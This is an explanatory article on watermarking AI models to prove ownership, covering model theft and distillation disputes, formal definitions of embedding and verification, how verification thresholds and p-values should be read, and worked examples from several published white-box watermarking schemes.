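# Watermarking AI models to prove ownership: embedding, verification and what the score should measure

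## What a model watermark is for

A model watermark is a secret trait that a developer puts into an AI model to recognise copies of it later. The trait may lie in the numbers that make up the model, or it may appear only when someone asks the model certain unusual questions. The developer embeds the mark using secret data, called the key, and later tests a suspect model for it. This test, called verification, produces a score. Developers hope to base a claim of ownership on a high score, and much of the difficulty is in working out how far the score supports that claim.

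### Costly to make, cheap to copy

Most current AI models are neural networks, which compute an output from an input by doing a long sequence of simple arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer sets the weights by running examples through the network, comparing each output with the desired one, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. The weights usually stay fixed after training. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

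Nearly all the expense of building a model goes into finding good weights. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer also pays for data, staff and failed attempts. The result is a file that can fit on an ordinary portable drive. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, has about 72 billion weights, which take up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who has the file can run the model without repeating any of the work.

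### How models are taken

An employee, an intruder or a partner who received the file in confidence can leak a model's weights. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, appeared on a public forum about a week after release.

Open weights raise a different problem because the developer publishes them on purpose, under a licence that may require credit, forbid commercial use or restrict what people build on the model. A company that renames such a model and sells it as its own work breaks the licence, even though it obtained the weights legitimately.

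Distillation requires no access to the weights. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model through its paid service, keeps the answers and trains a "student" model on them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a small example in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B. The student does not gain all of the teacher's abilities, but it may gain selected skills at much lower cost.

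An owner's grounds for complaint depend on how the model was copied. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service when the resulting model would compete with them. Copyright may be of little help. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that, under traditional doctrine, copyright requires a human author, which a model's answers lack, and that distillation copies behaviour rather than files or code. A watermark can help to establish where a model came from, but whether its maker did anything wrong depends on the licence, the contract and the law.

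### The distillation warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. According to the agencies, these firms have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies consider distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. They also dispute the best-known figure for the cost of a Chinese model, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

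In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. That averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day for Alibaba, 0.9 million for DeepSeek and 0.25 million for Moonshot. These counts don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers'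 operations called it one factor among several.

None of the six accused firms answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson urging the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including US companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

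A provider compiled the published traffic totals from its own records, after attributing accounts that their operators had tried to disguise. Outsiders cannot check that attribution from the totals, which also don't show what was done with the answers. The agencies' document lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. This may be only a slip in a long list, but it is the kind that sceptics seize on, and some researchers were already sceptical. In July, Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence for earlier US claims about Kimi K3.

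A watermark that survived distillation would add another kind of evidence. It would be in the suspect model itself, and people who do not trust the accuser could test for it.

### Owner, suspect and judge

Ownership disputes over models involve three parties. The owner is the developer who claims that a model derives from its own. The suspect is the model under test, and its operator is the company that runs it. The judge is whoever decides the dispute, which may be a court, an arbitrator, a regulator or a model-hosting website that has received a complaint. The owner holds the key and wants a high score, while the operator wants a low one and can alter the model before anyone examines it. The judge has reason to trust neither, so a test that satisfies the owner's engineers may carry little weight with the judge.

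The tests a judge can run depend on the judge's access to the suspect model. With white-box access, the judge has the model's weights and can look for a pattern at the places the key specifies, inspect the model's intermediate results, or run it on any input. This access is easy to get if the suspect's operator has published the weights, but otherwise requires the operator's cooperation or a legal order. It is less useful against distillation, because a student model has its own weights, and a pattern that exists only in the teacher's weights does not carry over to them.

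With black-box access, the judge can only send questions and read the answers. Some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to different tokens, which gives the judge more evidence. Black-box tests require only a customer account, so most suspicions will have to be tested this way first. Their weakness is that the service may be passing questions to another company's model. In one of the 2026 cases, Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in a ten-day period, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi. Anyone who tested "Kimi" for a mark through such a connection could have been testing Claude. A high score would then have been evidence of relaying, but not of how Moonshot trained its model.

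### Watermarks, content watermarks and fingerprints

People use the word "watermark" for two different things, and often confuse both with fingerprints.

A model watermark identifies a model. Suppose a developer invents ten nonsensical questions that no ordinary user would ask and trains its model to give a prearranged answer to each. If a competitor's model gives the same answers, the developer has grounds to suspect that it is a copy.

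A content watermark identifies text, images or other material that a model has generated. A text service might use a key to divide the possible next tokens into two groups at every step, and slightly favour one group. Readers don't notice the difference, but a long passage contains more tokens from the favoured group than chance would produce, and someone with the key can count them. Content watermarks matter to ownership mainly because a student model trained on marked text may pick up the same bias.

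A fingerprint is a trait that the owner uses to recognise copies of a model but did not embed for that purpose. In 2024 the Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model that reads images, concluded that a team of students at Stanford had copied it. Part of their evidence was that both models could read ancient characters from a collection of bamboo strips at Tsinghua University. The skill had not been planted to catch copies, and came from scans the developers had annotated themselves and never published. The students withdrew their model and apologised. Fingerprinting does not affect the model's performance and works for models already in circulation, but the owner must argue that an unrelated model would not have developed the same trait. Coincidence is much easier to rule out with a watermark, because the owner chose the trait at random and in secret.

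### What happens to a copy

A copied model rarely stays unchanged, and its watermark has to survive the changes. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular task. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, or sets them to zero, so that the model runs faster. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but loses some precision. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, to get one model with some of the skills of each. Engineers routinely make these changes for ordinary reasons, so they may badly damage a watermark without knowing it is there.

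### Nine answers out of ten

The developer in the earlier example has ten secret questions. If each has ten possible answers and the developer picked the prearranged one at random, a model with no connection to the developer should match about one of the ten prearranged answers, but the suspect model matches nine.

To judge that score one needs an innocent explanation to compare it with. Statisticians call this the null hypothesis. Here it holds that someone trained the suspect independently, so that it hits each prearranged answer with probability 1/10, and that a hit on one question makes a hit on another no more likely. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a score at least as high as the one observed. There are ten ways to match exactly nine answers (one for each question the suspect might miss) and one way to match all ten:

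p = 10 × (0.1)⁹ × 0.9 + (0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000091

That is roughly one chance in 110 million.

A judge who expects to hear many cases also needs to fix a threshold in advance and declare the mark present when the score is at or above it. Two rates describe how well the threshold works. The false positive rate is how often the judge declares the mark present in a model to which the null hypothesis applies. The true positive rate is how often the judge declares it present in a model that carries the mark or descends from one that does. Suppose fine-tuning has damaged a genuine copy, so that it now gives each prearranged answer with probability 0.8 instead of 1.

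| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate for the damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | about 1 in 600 | 99.4% |
| 7 of 10 | about 1 in 110,000 | 87.9% |
| 9 of 10 | about 1 in 110 million | 37.6% |

With a stricter threshold, an owner makes fewer false accusations but misses more copies. The right threshold depends on the consequences of an accusation and on how many models the owner intends to test. At a rate of one false alarm in 600, an owner who tests several thousand unrelated models should expect to wrongly flag a few of them as copies.

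The p-value of one in 110 million is the probability that an innocent model would score at least nine out of ten, assuming that innocent models match one answer in ten. It is easy to misread as the probability that the suspect is innocent. The assumed match rate can also be wrong. If the developer had chosen questions whose prearranged answers came naturally to any competent model, so that unrelated models matched half of them, the same score would have a p-value of 11/1,024, or about one in 93.

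## Generating a key, embedding a mark and verifying it

The developer with ten secret questions had to choose the questions and their answers, train the model on them, and later ask a suspect model the questions. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) defined these steps as three algorithms and stated what a sound scheme must guarantee. They modelled their definition on ones from cryptography, and later papers still build on it.

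### Three algorithms for two stages

- KeyGen() takes no model as input. It returns a secret marking key, mk, and a verification key, vk, which the owner can publish.
- Mark(M, mk) takes a model M and the marking key, and returns a marked model M′.
- Verify(mk, vk, M) takes both keys and a suspect model, and returns 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it is not.

In Adi and colleagues' scheme, the marking key is essentially a trigger set of secret inputs, each paired with a prearranged answer. The verification key is a sealed record that fixes the set's contents without revealing them.

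The key must be generated first because embedding and verification both need it, and they may be done years apart by different people. KeyGen takes no model as input, so a key generated honestly cannot have been fitted to an existing model. But a dishonest claimant could ask a competitor's model ten odd questions, write down its answers and present the list as a secret key. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues require the owner to publish vk before anyone runs Verify.

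Some schemes depart from this pattern. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of eleven schemes, describes a group in which the owner needs the trained model to make the key, for instance because the key consists of images altered to fool that model. In *OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023), a trusted authority, rather than the owner, computes the key from a string that the user supplies, so nobody can register a key of their own design.

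### Five properties and whom they protect

Adi and colleagues list five properties, all involving an honest owner who trains a model M, runs KeyGen and marks M to get M′. Two are conditions on the result, and three are games that any attacker limited to a feasible (polynomial) running time should almost never win. "Almost never" means that the chance of winning shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the owner enlarges the key by adding triggers.

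Correctness requires Verify(mk, vk, M′) = 1 with certainty. It protects the owner, whose own key will always recognise an unaltered copy.

The scheme must also preserve the model's function, so M′ should be about as accurate as M on ordinary inputs. Otherwise, the owner's customers would get worse answers because of the mark.

Non-trivial ownership protects developers from ownership claims prepared before their models existed. The attacker first produces a key pair (mk′, vk′), knowing how the scheme works but not which model it will face. The owner then trains and marks a model, M′, and the attacker wins if Verify(mk′, vk′, M′) = 1. An attacker may run KeyGen as an honest owner would, so the property implies that an honest key almost never matches a model that someone else later trains independently. Later papers often state this as a separate requirement, under inconsistent names. *Provably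 Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) calls it soundness, *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) calls it integrity, and *VertMark* (2026) calls it reliability, a word that *TATTOOED* uses for the recognition of genuine marks.

Unremovability protects the owner against a thief. The attacker receives M′ and vk, can look up the correct answer to any ordinary input, and returns an altered model M″. The attacker wins if M″ is about as accurate as the original and Verify(mk, vk, M″) = 0. No scheme can stop every such attacker, because one could ignore the stolen copy and train a new model from scratch. Adi and colleagues' proof therefore covers only attackers who use far less time than training would take. Christ and colleagues instead limit the attacker's knowledge, assuming that someone who has seen the marked weights remains uncertain,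 in a specified way, about the original ones. They also set an explicit limit on how much quality the altered model can lose, where Adi and colleagues use only an "approximately equal" sign. Lukas and colleagues, who ran removal attacks, counted an attack as successful only if the model lost at most five percentage points of accuracy.

In the unforgeability game, the attacker again receives M′ and vk, but returns a model M″ and a marking key mk′. The attacker wins if Verify(mk′, vk, M″) = 1. Because the real owner published vk, winning amounts to impersonating the owner. Unforgeability protects both the owner and any judge who relies on vk. It does not stop a thief from adding a second mark to the stolen model under a fresh key pair, which Adi and colleagues call ownership piracy and treat separately.

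### The embedding objective

Most schemes embed the mark during training, by adding a second goal to the usual one. The quantity that training reduces is called the loss. In the general form that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, give, the total loss is

L(M′) = L_task(M′) + λ × L_mark(M′, K, m)

The task loss L_task is high when the model does its ordinary work badly. The watermark loss L_mark is high when reading the model with the key K would not recover the payload m, the string of bits that the mark encodes. The owner chooses a positive number λ (lambda), and each small adjustment of the weights is the ordinary adjustment plus λ times one that strengthens the mark.

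Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) introduced this objective for model watermarks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, using λ = 0.01. They reasoned that many settings of a large network's weights perform almost equally well, so the extra term only has to steer training towards one that also encodes the payload.

Lambda sets the trade-off between watermark loss and task loss. Once training has converged, any small change that lowers the watermark loss by an amount δ raises the task loss by about λδ. At λ = 0.01, a hundred units of watermark loss count the same as one unit of task loss. At λ = 0, training embeds no mark. A larger λ generally gives a firmer mark but leaves training less freedom to reduce the task loss. Values of λ from different schemes are not comparable, because each scheme measures its watermark loss on its own scale.

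The two loss terms can take other forms. *ActiveMark* (2025), a scheme for image models, replaces the task loss with the distance between the marked and the original model's internal representations of an image. Fu and Li use several weighted terms, one of which penalises the model for responding to a trigger before the owner has applied the secret key. Adi and colleagues have no explicit λ, but they add two trigger images to each batch of 100 training images, and changing that number has a similar effect to changing λ. Pagnotta and colleagues skip the second loss and add a keyed pattern directly to the weights, multiplied by a strength factor that they tune to avoid harming the model.

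### Zero-bit and multi-bit marks

A verifier can only check whether a zero-bit mark is present. With a multi-bit mark, according to *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023), the verifier can extract a sequence of bits without knowing it in advance. By giving each customer a copy with a different 8-bit payload, an owner can identify which of up to 256 customers leaked the model.

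Adi and colleagues' Verify is zero-bit, since it only checks whether a model carries a known mark. Li and colleagues' Verify returns the payload with the lowest watermark loss for the given model and key. It returns a payload even for a model that has never carried a mark, so somebody still has to compare the result with the payload the owner claims. In *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026), several developers adapt a model in turn and each adds a payload. One function extracts a payload with a developer's key, and a separate function checks it against that developer's claim.

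*Neural Network Traceability* (2025), from the standards body MPAI, similarly distinguishes detection (looking for a known mark) from decoding (extracting the payload). The engineering association IEEE (2026) has adopted version 1 of this specification as standard 3309-2026.

Verifiers with access to the weights use both zero-bit and multi-bit marks. Black-box marks are more often zero-bit, as *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) notes, but the classification isn't always clear. Lukas and colleagues list Adi and colleagues' scheme as multi-bit, while *BlackMarks* (2019) lists it as zero-bit. The disagreement is understandable because an owner who picks the answers to a trigger set can encode a message in them (with eight possible answers, each trigger can carry three bits), but Adi and colleagues' Verify algorithm doesn't output that message.

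### From a reading to a decision

The definition treats Verify as a single step, but in Adi and colleagues' own construction it consists of three checks. The first confirms that the prearranged answers are wrong, so that nobody can pass off ordinary correct answers as a secret mark. The second compares the trigger set with the published record. Only the third tests the suspect model, which must give the prearranged answer to all but a small share, ε, of the triggers. The owner or the judge has to choose this threshold.

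In general, verification has five steps, each involving a choice: the verifier reads the suspect model, compares the reading with the key, computes a score, applies a threshold and announces a decision.

Verifying a mark involves judgement. Adi and colleagues adapted a marked image classifier to a new collection of photographs, which meant replacing its output layer, the part that produces the final answer. To look for the mark, they put the original layer back, and the model then gave 72% of the prearranged answers. An unmarked model of the same kind had given 7% on the original task. The adapted model passes Verify if ε is 0.3 and fails if it is 0.1. The 72% itself depends on restoring the original layer, which a judge who could only send questions to the suspect model could not have done.

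Other schemes involve similar choices. Pagnotta and colleagues subtract the owner's stored original weights from the suspect's before reading, so a judge has to trust the stored copy. They also use an error-correcting code, which repairs misread bits before anyone counts them, so a perfect match may hide considerable damage. Li and colleagues suggest that the judge disturb the suspect's weights slightly at random, read the payload several times and take a majority vote on each bit. In *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025), a black-box scheme, every bit has its own triggers and threshold, so some decisions come before the overall score.

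For a multi-bit mark, the comparison usually counts agreeing bits. If a is the claimed payload, b is the reading and both have N bits, then

match score = (number of positions where a and b agree) / N

This formula counts every bit equally, regardless of how clearly each one was recovered. Christ and colleagues instead use a key that lists small random changes to the model's weights. Their score multiplies each planted change by the change found in the suspect model and adds up the results, so larger planted changes count for more.

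A match score means little without a threshold. Lukas and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed gave no method for setting one, so they derived thresholds themselves from the scores of unmarked models. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the threshold was about 0.58 for Uchida and colleagues' scheme and 0.62 for BlackMarks, so a score of 0.60 would verify the mark under the first scheme but not the second. Across all the schemes and both image collections they used, the thresholds ranged from 0.0018 to 0.8073.

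Pagnotta and colleagues' Verify returns 1 only if at least 90% of the bits match, but they write in the same paper that anything above 58% can count as reasonable proof. A suspect model that matches 70% of the bits would therefore fail Verify even though the match could count as reasonable proof. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) sets its threshold at 88.28% of 256 bits, which it derives from the chance that a forged key would match at least as many.

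Someone who sees only a yes-or-no verdict cannot tell whether the match was perfect or barely passed, or whether the verifier repaired the reading first. Counting verdicts over many models doesn't recover this detail, and the count can also mislead. In MPAI's test procedure, the tester takes a set of unmarked networks, makes several marked versions of each, and divides the number of false alarms by the total number of networks, marked and unmarked. With ten unmarked networks and nine marked versions of each, a detector that always returned yes would raise ten false alarms among 100 networks. The reported false alarm rate would be 10%, even though the detector was wrong about every unmarked network.

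### Eight bits, one error

In a small example of a white-box scheme, the owner assigns the payload 10110010 to one customer. KeyGen picks eight secret pairs of weights, and a pair encodes 1 if its first weight is larger and 0 otherwise. The owner publishes a sealed record of the pairs and the payload. The Mark algorithm then trains the model with a watermark loss that penalises any pair whose difference has the wrong sign or is too close to zero. After training, all eight bits read correctly.

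The customer leaks the model, and a competitor fine-tunes it, which shifts the weights. A judge later obtains the competitor's weights and subtracts the second weight of each pair from the first:

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +0.31 | −0.22 | +0.18 | −0.01 | −0.27 | −0.35 | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

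Seven of the eight bits agree, so the match score is 0.875. If the threshold is 0.85, Verify returns 1 and the judge finds for the owner. Raising the threshold to 0.90 makes Verify return 0, and the judge finds for the competitor, even though the weights, key, reading and score are the same.

The strength of the evidence doesn't depend on the threshold. If each of the eight bits is as likely to match as not in an unrelated model, independently of the others, the chance of seven or more matches is 9/256, or about 3.5%. The threshold changes only the false positive rate, which is about 3.5% at 0.85 and 1/256, or about 0.4%, at 0.90. Seven matches give a score of 0.875, which passes at 0.85 and fails at 0.90, so an owner who chose the threshold after seeing the score could get either verdict.

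The score leaves out the size of each difference. The fourth difference missed the right side of zero by 0.01, which looks like slight damage to a genuine mark. A difference of −0.40 would have been harder to explain as slight damage, but the score would still have been 0.875.

A percentage match is also hard to interpret without the length of the payload. On this 8-bit mark, Pagnotta and colleagues' figure of 58% comes to five matching bits, and an unrelated model would match at least five by chance about 36% of the time. With 256 bits, an unrelated model would match more than 58% by chance only about once in 200 tries.

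## Marks written into a model's weights

The eight-bit example stored each bit in the difference between two weights. Uchida and colleagues tried this in 2017, in the earliest scheme for watermarking a neural network, but found it better to make every bit depend on a whole layer. They read each bit as the sign of a weighted sum of the layer's weights, with secret coefficients. Language-model schemes from 2025 and 2026 still use much the same method.

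### Reading bits as signs

Uchida and colleagues put the payload into one layer of an image classifier. The layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that respond to particular patterns in the input. An engineer can shuffle the filters and rearrange the next layer's weights to match without changing the network's answers. The owner therefore averages the filters position by position, which gives a list of M numbers, w, that doesn't depend on the filters' order.

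The key is a secret matrix X with one row for each payload bit and one column for each entry of w. To read bit j, the verifier multiplies each entry of w by the matching number in row j and adds up the products, an operation known as projection:

s_j = X_j1 w_1 + X_j2 w_2 + … + X_jM w_M

The bit is 1 if s_j is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

To embed a payload m, the owner trains the network with a watermark loss that pushes each sum to the correct side of zero. The sigmoid function, y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−s_j)), converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy between these numbers and the payload:

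L_mark = −Σ_j [m_j log y_j + (1 − m_j) log(1 − y_j)]

A sum well on the correct side of zero adds almost nothing to the loss, while a sum on the wrong side adds more the further it is from zero. Training changes only the weights, not the key.

Suppose a layer has two filters, each with four weights, one for each output of the previous layer. The filters are (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.5), so their average is w = (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2). The payload is the two bits 10, and the rows of the key are (1, 2, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 2, 1). Multiplying w by each row, entry by entry, and adding the products gives −0.4 for both rows. A negative sum gives a 0, so the extracted bits are 00 and the first bit is wrong.

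Both values of y are about 0.40. To reduce the loss, training moves w by a small multiple of (m_1 − y_1) times the first row plus (m_2 − y_2) times the second, which here is 0.60 × row 1 − 0.40 × row 2. With a multiplier of 0.1, one step corrects the reading:

| | w | First sum | Second sum | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.40, −0.20, 0.20, −0.20) | −0.40 | −0.40 | 00 |
| After | (0.50, −0.12, 0.06, −0.18) | +0.02 | −0.68 | 10 |

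The first sum is barely positive, and slight damage would flip it. Further steps would move it away from zero.

### 256 bits in an image classifier

Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits while training a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The marked layer had 64 filters of 576 weights each, so w had 576 entries. They compared three kinds of key:

| Key | Each row of X contains | Test error | Watermark loss |
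|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | – | 8.04% | – |
| Random | a random number for every entry of w | 7.97% | 0.0005 |
| Difference | one 1 and one −1, otherwise zeros | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Direct | a single 1, otherwise zeros | 8.21% | 0.124 |

The test errors hardly separate the keys. The models made between 797 and 837 mistakes on 10,000 test images, and sampling alone would vary such a count by about 27. The watermark loss separates the keys much better, since the random key's loss was less than a hundredth of either of the others.

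This is because, with a direct key, raising one sum by 3 requires raising a single entry of w by 3. That entry is an average over 64 filters, so the 64 weights being averaged must also rise by 3 on average, which is a large change for a trained network. With a random key, all 576 entries contribute to the sum, so typical shifts of about 0.005 per entry are enough. Embedding 256 bits at once requires larger shifts because the sums share the same entries, but these are still only about 0.1 per entry.

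The choice of key also affects secrecy. With the direct key, many of the layer's weights bunched around 2, and with the difference key, most moved away from zero in both directions. Anyone who plotted the weights might notice either pattern. The random key left the weights' distribution looking much the same as before.

In experiments by Uchida and colleagues, embedding a mark in a finished network harmed accuracy less when the network was also trained on its task. They tried editing the weights without the task loss, keeping them close to their original values. Getting all 256 bits right this way raised the test error from 8.04% to 10.57%. When they instead fine-tuned a finished network with both the task loss and the embedding loss, the error was 7.70%, against 7.66% for the same fine-tuning without a mark.

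The size of w limited the payload in practice. With a 2,048-bit payload, the network's test error was 7.75% when the mark was in a layer with 2,304 averaged entries and 8.93% when it was in a layer with 1,152. In the smaller layer, training had to control 2,048 signs with only 1,152 numbers, so Uchida and colleagues advise keeping the payload shorter than w.

All 256 bits of the mark survived further training on CIFAR-10, whether the network had first been trained on the same photographs or on a different collection. The researchers still read every bit correctly after pruning the smallest 65% of the marked layer's weights, and found two errors after pruning 80%. Small weights contribute little to the sums, so removing them rarely changes a sign.

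A second watermark did more damage. When Uchida and colleagues embedded another 256 bits in the same layer under a new key, 30.9% of the original bits flipped in the layer with 576 entries, but only 0.4% flipped in the one with 2,304. Nagai, Uchida and colleagues overwrote the mark with 2,048 bits in a longer version of the paper, *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). About half the original bits were then wrong in the two smaller layers, as expected by chance, and 35.5% were wrong in the largest.

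Nagai and colleagues also distilled the marked network into a new one that started from random weights. The new network's test error was 8.40%, close to the original's 8.05%, but the mark did not transfer, since 54% of the watermark bits read from the new network were wrong.

### Functional Subspace Watermarking

Some language-model schemes still read the mark directly from the weights. Zhang and colleagues' LineageMark, for example, uses the signs of keyed projections of the weights. Others change the weights but read the mark from the numbers the model computes on chosen inputs. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* calls the first kind static and the second dynamic. Like static schemes, dynamic ones can require white-box access, because customers normally can't see the model's intermediate numbers.

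In a language model, these intermediate numbers include each token's hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that every layer revises. In *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its hidden states on a secret set of inputs shift in secret directions. They read the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer, such as the 16th of 32.

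The first step is to choose a small set of directions, called a subspace. Ding and colleagues look for directions that matter to the model's predictions, so that a thief cannot suppress them without harming the model, and that compression disturbs little. For a direction u, they maximise the ratio

ρ(u) = (uᵀFu) / (uᵀCu)

The matrix F measures how strongly a small shift of the hidden state affects the prediction loss. The matrix C measures how much simulated compression moves the hidden state. The simulation reduces the state to a quarter as many dimensions, adds random noise, or sets about a tenth of its entries to zero. Finding the best directions means solving Fu = ρCu, a standard linear algebra problem called the generalised eigenvalue problem.

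The very highest-ranked directions are too sensitive to alter safely. Ding and colleagues therefore discard those whose ratio exceeds 60% of the maximum, along with those below 0.01% of it, and keep the best of the rest. They tried subspaces of 8 to 64 dimensions. If the columns of U are the chosen directions, r(x) is the hidden state for input x, and μ is the original model's average hidden state, then the coordinates in the subspace are

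z(x) = Uᵀ(r(x) − μ)

The key contains one secret vector b_j for each payload bit, and the payload gives each vector a target sign t_j, either +1 or −1. The vectors are orthogonal, so shifting z along one doesn't change the readings along the others. During fine-tuning, the watermark loss penalises any secret input for which t_j(b_j · z)/|b_j| is below 5. Another term keeps z close to its original value on ordinary text. To read a bit, the verifier averages (b_j · z)/|b_j| over the secret inputs and takes the sign of the result.

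The verifier also computes an overall score, S, by multiplying each average by its target sign and averaging over the bits. Ding and colleagues treat S as normally distributed around zero when there is no mark, with standard deviation σ₀. For a threshold T, this gives

false positive rate = ½ erfc(T / (√2 σ₀))

where erfc is the standard function for the tails of a normal distribution.

Their published thresholds don't quite follow this formula. The figures for Mistral-7B fit a normal distribution centred on −0.22, and those for DeepSeek-7B fit one centred on −0.09, which are the two models' scores without the mark. The error rates therefore appear to describe variation around an unmarked version of the same model, which is a narrower null hypothesis than an unrelated developer's model. The unmarked Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.37, so it is not always safe to assume a mean of zero.

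The standard deviations implied by the thresholds also differ, at about 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for DeepSeek, so raw scores from different models are not comparable. Mistral's score of 3.84 passes the threshold for a false positive rate of one in a million but fails the threshold for one in 100 million, while DeepSeek's lower score of 3.75 easily passes both.

Ding and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The bit accuracies they report come in steps of 12.5%, which implies an eight-bit payload. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

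| Model | Perplexity, unmarked → marked | Score, unmarked → marked | Score after distillation | Correct bits after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.30 → 5.91 | 0.47 → 6.09 | 5.84 | 7 of 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.83 → 6.20 | −0.03 → 4.00 | 3.17 | 5 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.35 → 7.24 | 1.37 → 5.09 | 3.14 | 6 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.68 → 17.25 | −0.22 → 3.84 | 3.23 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 59.52 → 77.31 | −0.09 → 3.75 | 1.66 | 8 of 8 |

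All eight bits were read correctly before any attack. After pruning, quantization or added noise, every model kept at least 82% of its score and at least seven correct bits. Fine-tuning cut DeepSeek's score to 0.66 but left all eight bits intact.

Distillation produced weaker evidence. Llama-3 kept 79% of its score, but only five of its recovered bits were correct. Chance alone often produces that many, as in the earlier eight-bit example, so the recovered payload is very weak evidence. DeepSeek kept only 44% of its score but all of its bits. The score and the number of correct bits can differ this much because S averages the sizes of the projections, so a few large ones can keep it high even when several others have the wrong sign.

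Some of the distillation results also depend on a favourable choice of subspace size. Ding and colleagues tried five sizes for each model. For Mistral and the two Llama models, they report the size that best preserved the score after the attack, and for Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, one that came within two percentage points of the best. Mistral's reported figures use 64 dimensions. With 16, its score after distillation was −4.34 and only two of eight bits were correct. An owner has to choose the size before knowing what a thief will do. Ding and colleagues also cite a margin of 3.06 over the strictest threshold as evidence that DeepSeek's mark survives distillation, but they calculate it from the score before the attack. With the score after the attack, the margin is about 0.96.

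Ding and colleagues assume that the copy preserves the original's main internal representations. Their guarantees therefore don't cover the hardest case, a student that is free to arrange its hidden states differently. Nagai and colleagues lost their mark in this case.

### Marks in facts and in adapters

Two unrelated schemes from 2025 share the name SEAL. The later one, *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), attaches each payload bit to a fact the model already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For each fact, it generates two random directions at right angles to each other, one for 0 and one for 1. It then edits the weights so that the hidden state for "Paris" points towards the direction for the chosen bit, while the model still answers "France". The verifier reads the bit by checking which direction is closer to the hidden state. This is again a sign reading, since it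 gives the same result as taking the sign of the hidden state's projection onto the difference between the two directions.

Dai and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. With white-box access, they read payloads of 64 to 512 bits with an average error rate of at most 0.95% for any attack. This is less reassuring because the fine-tuning and distillation attacks changed only layers 5 to 10 by default, although the paper names deeper layers as likely places for a mark, and because the marked model in the distillation test was the student, learning from another teacher. The distillation test therefore shows that a marked model can learn new things without losing its mark, but doesn't test whether the mark passes to a student that copies the marked model's answers.

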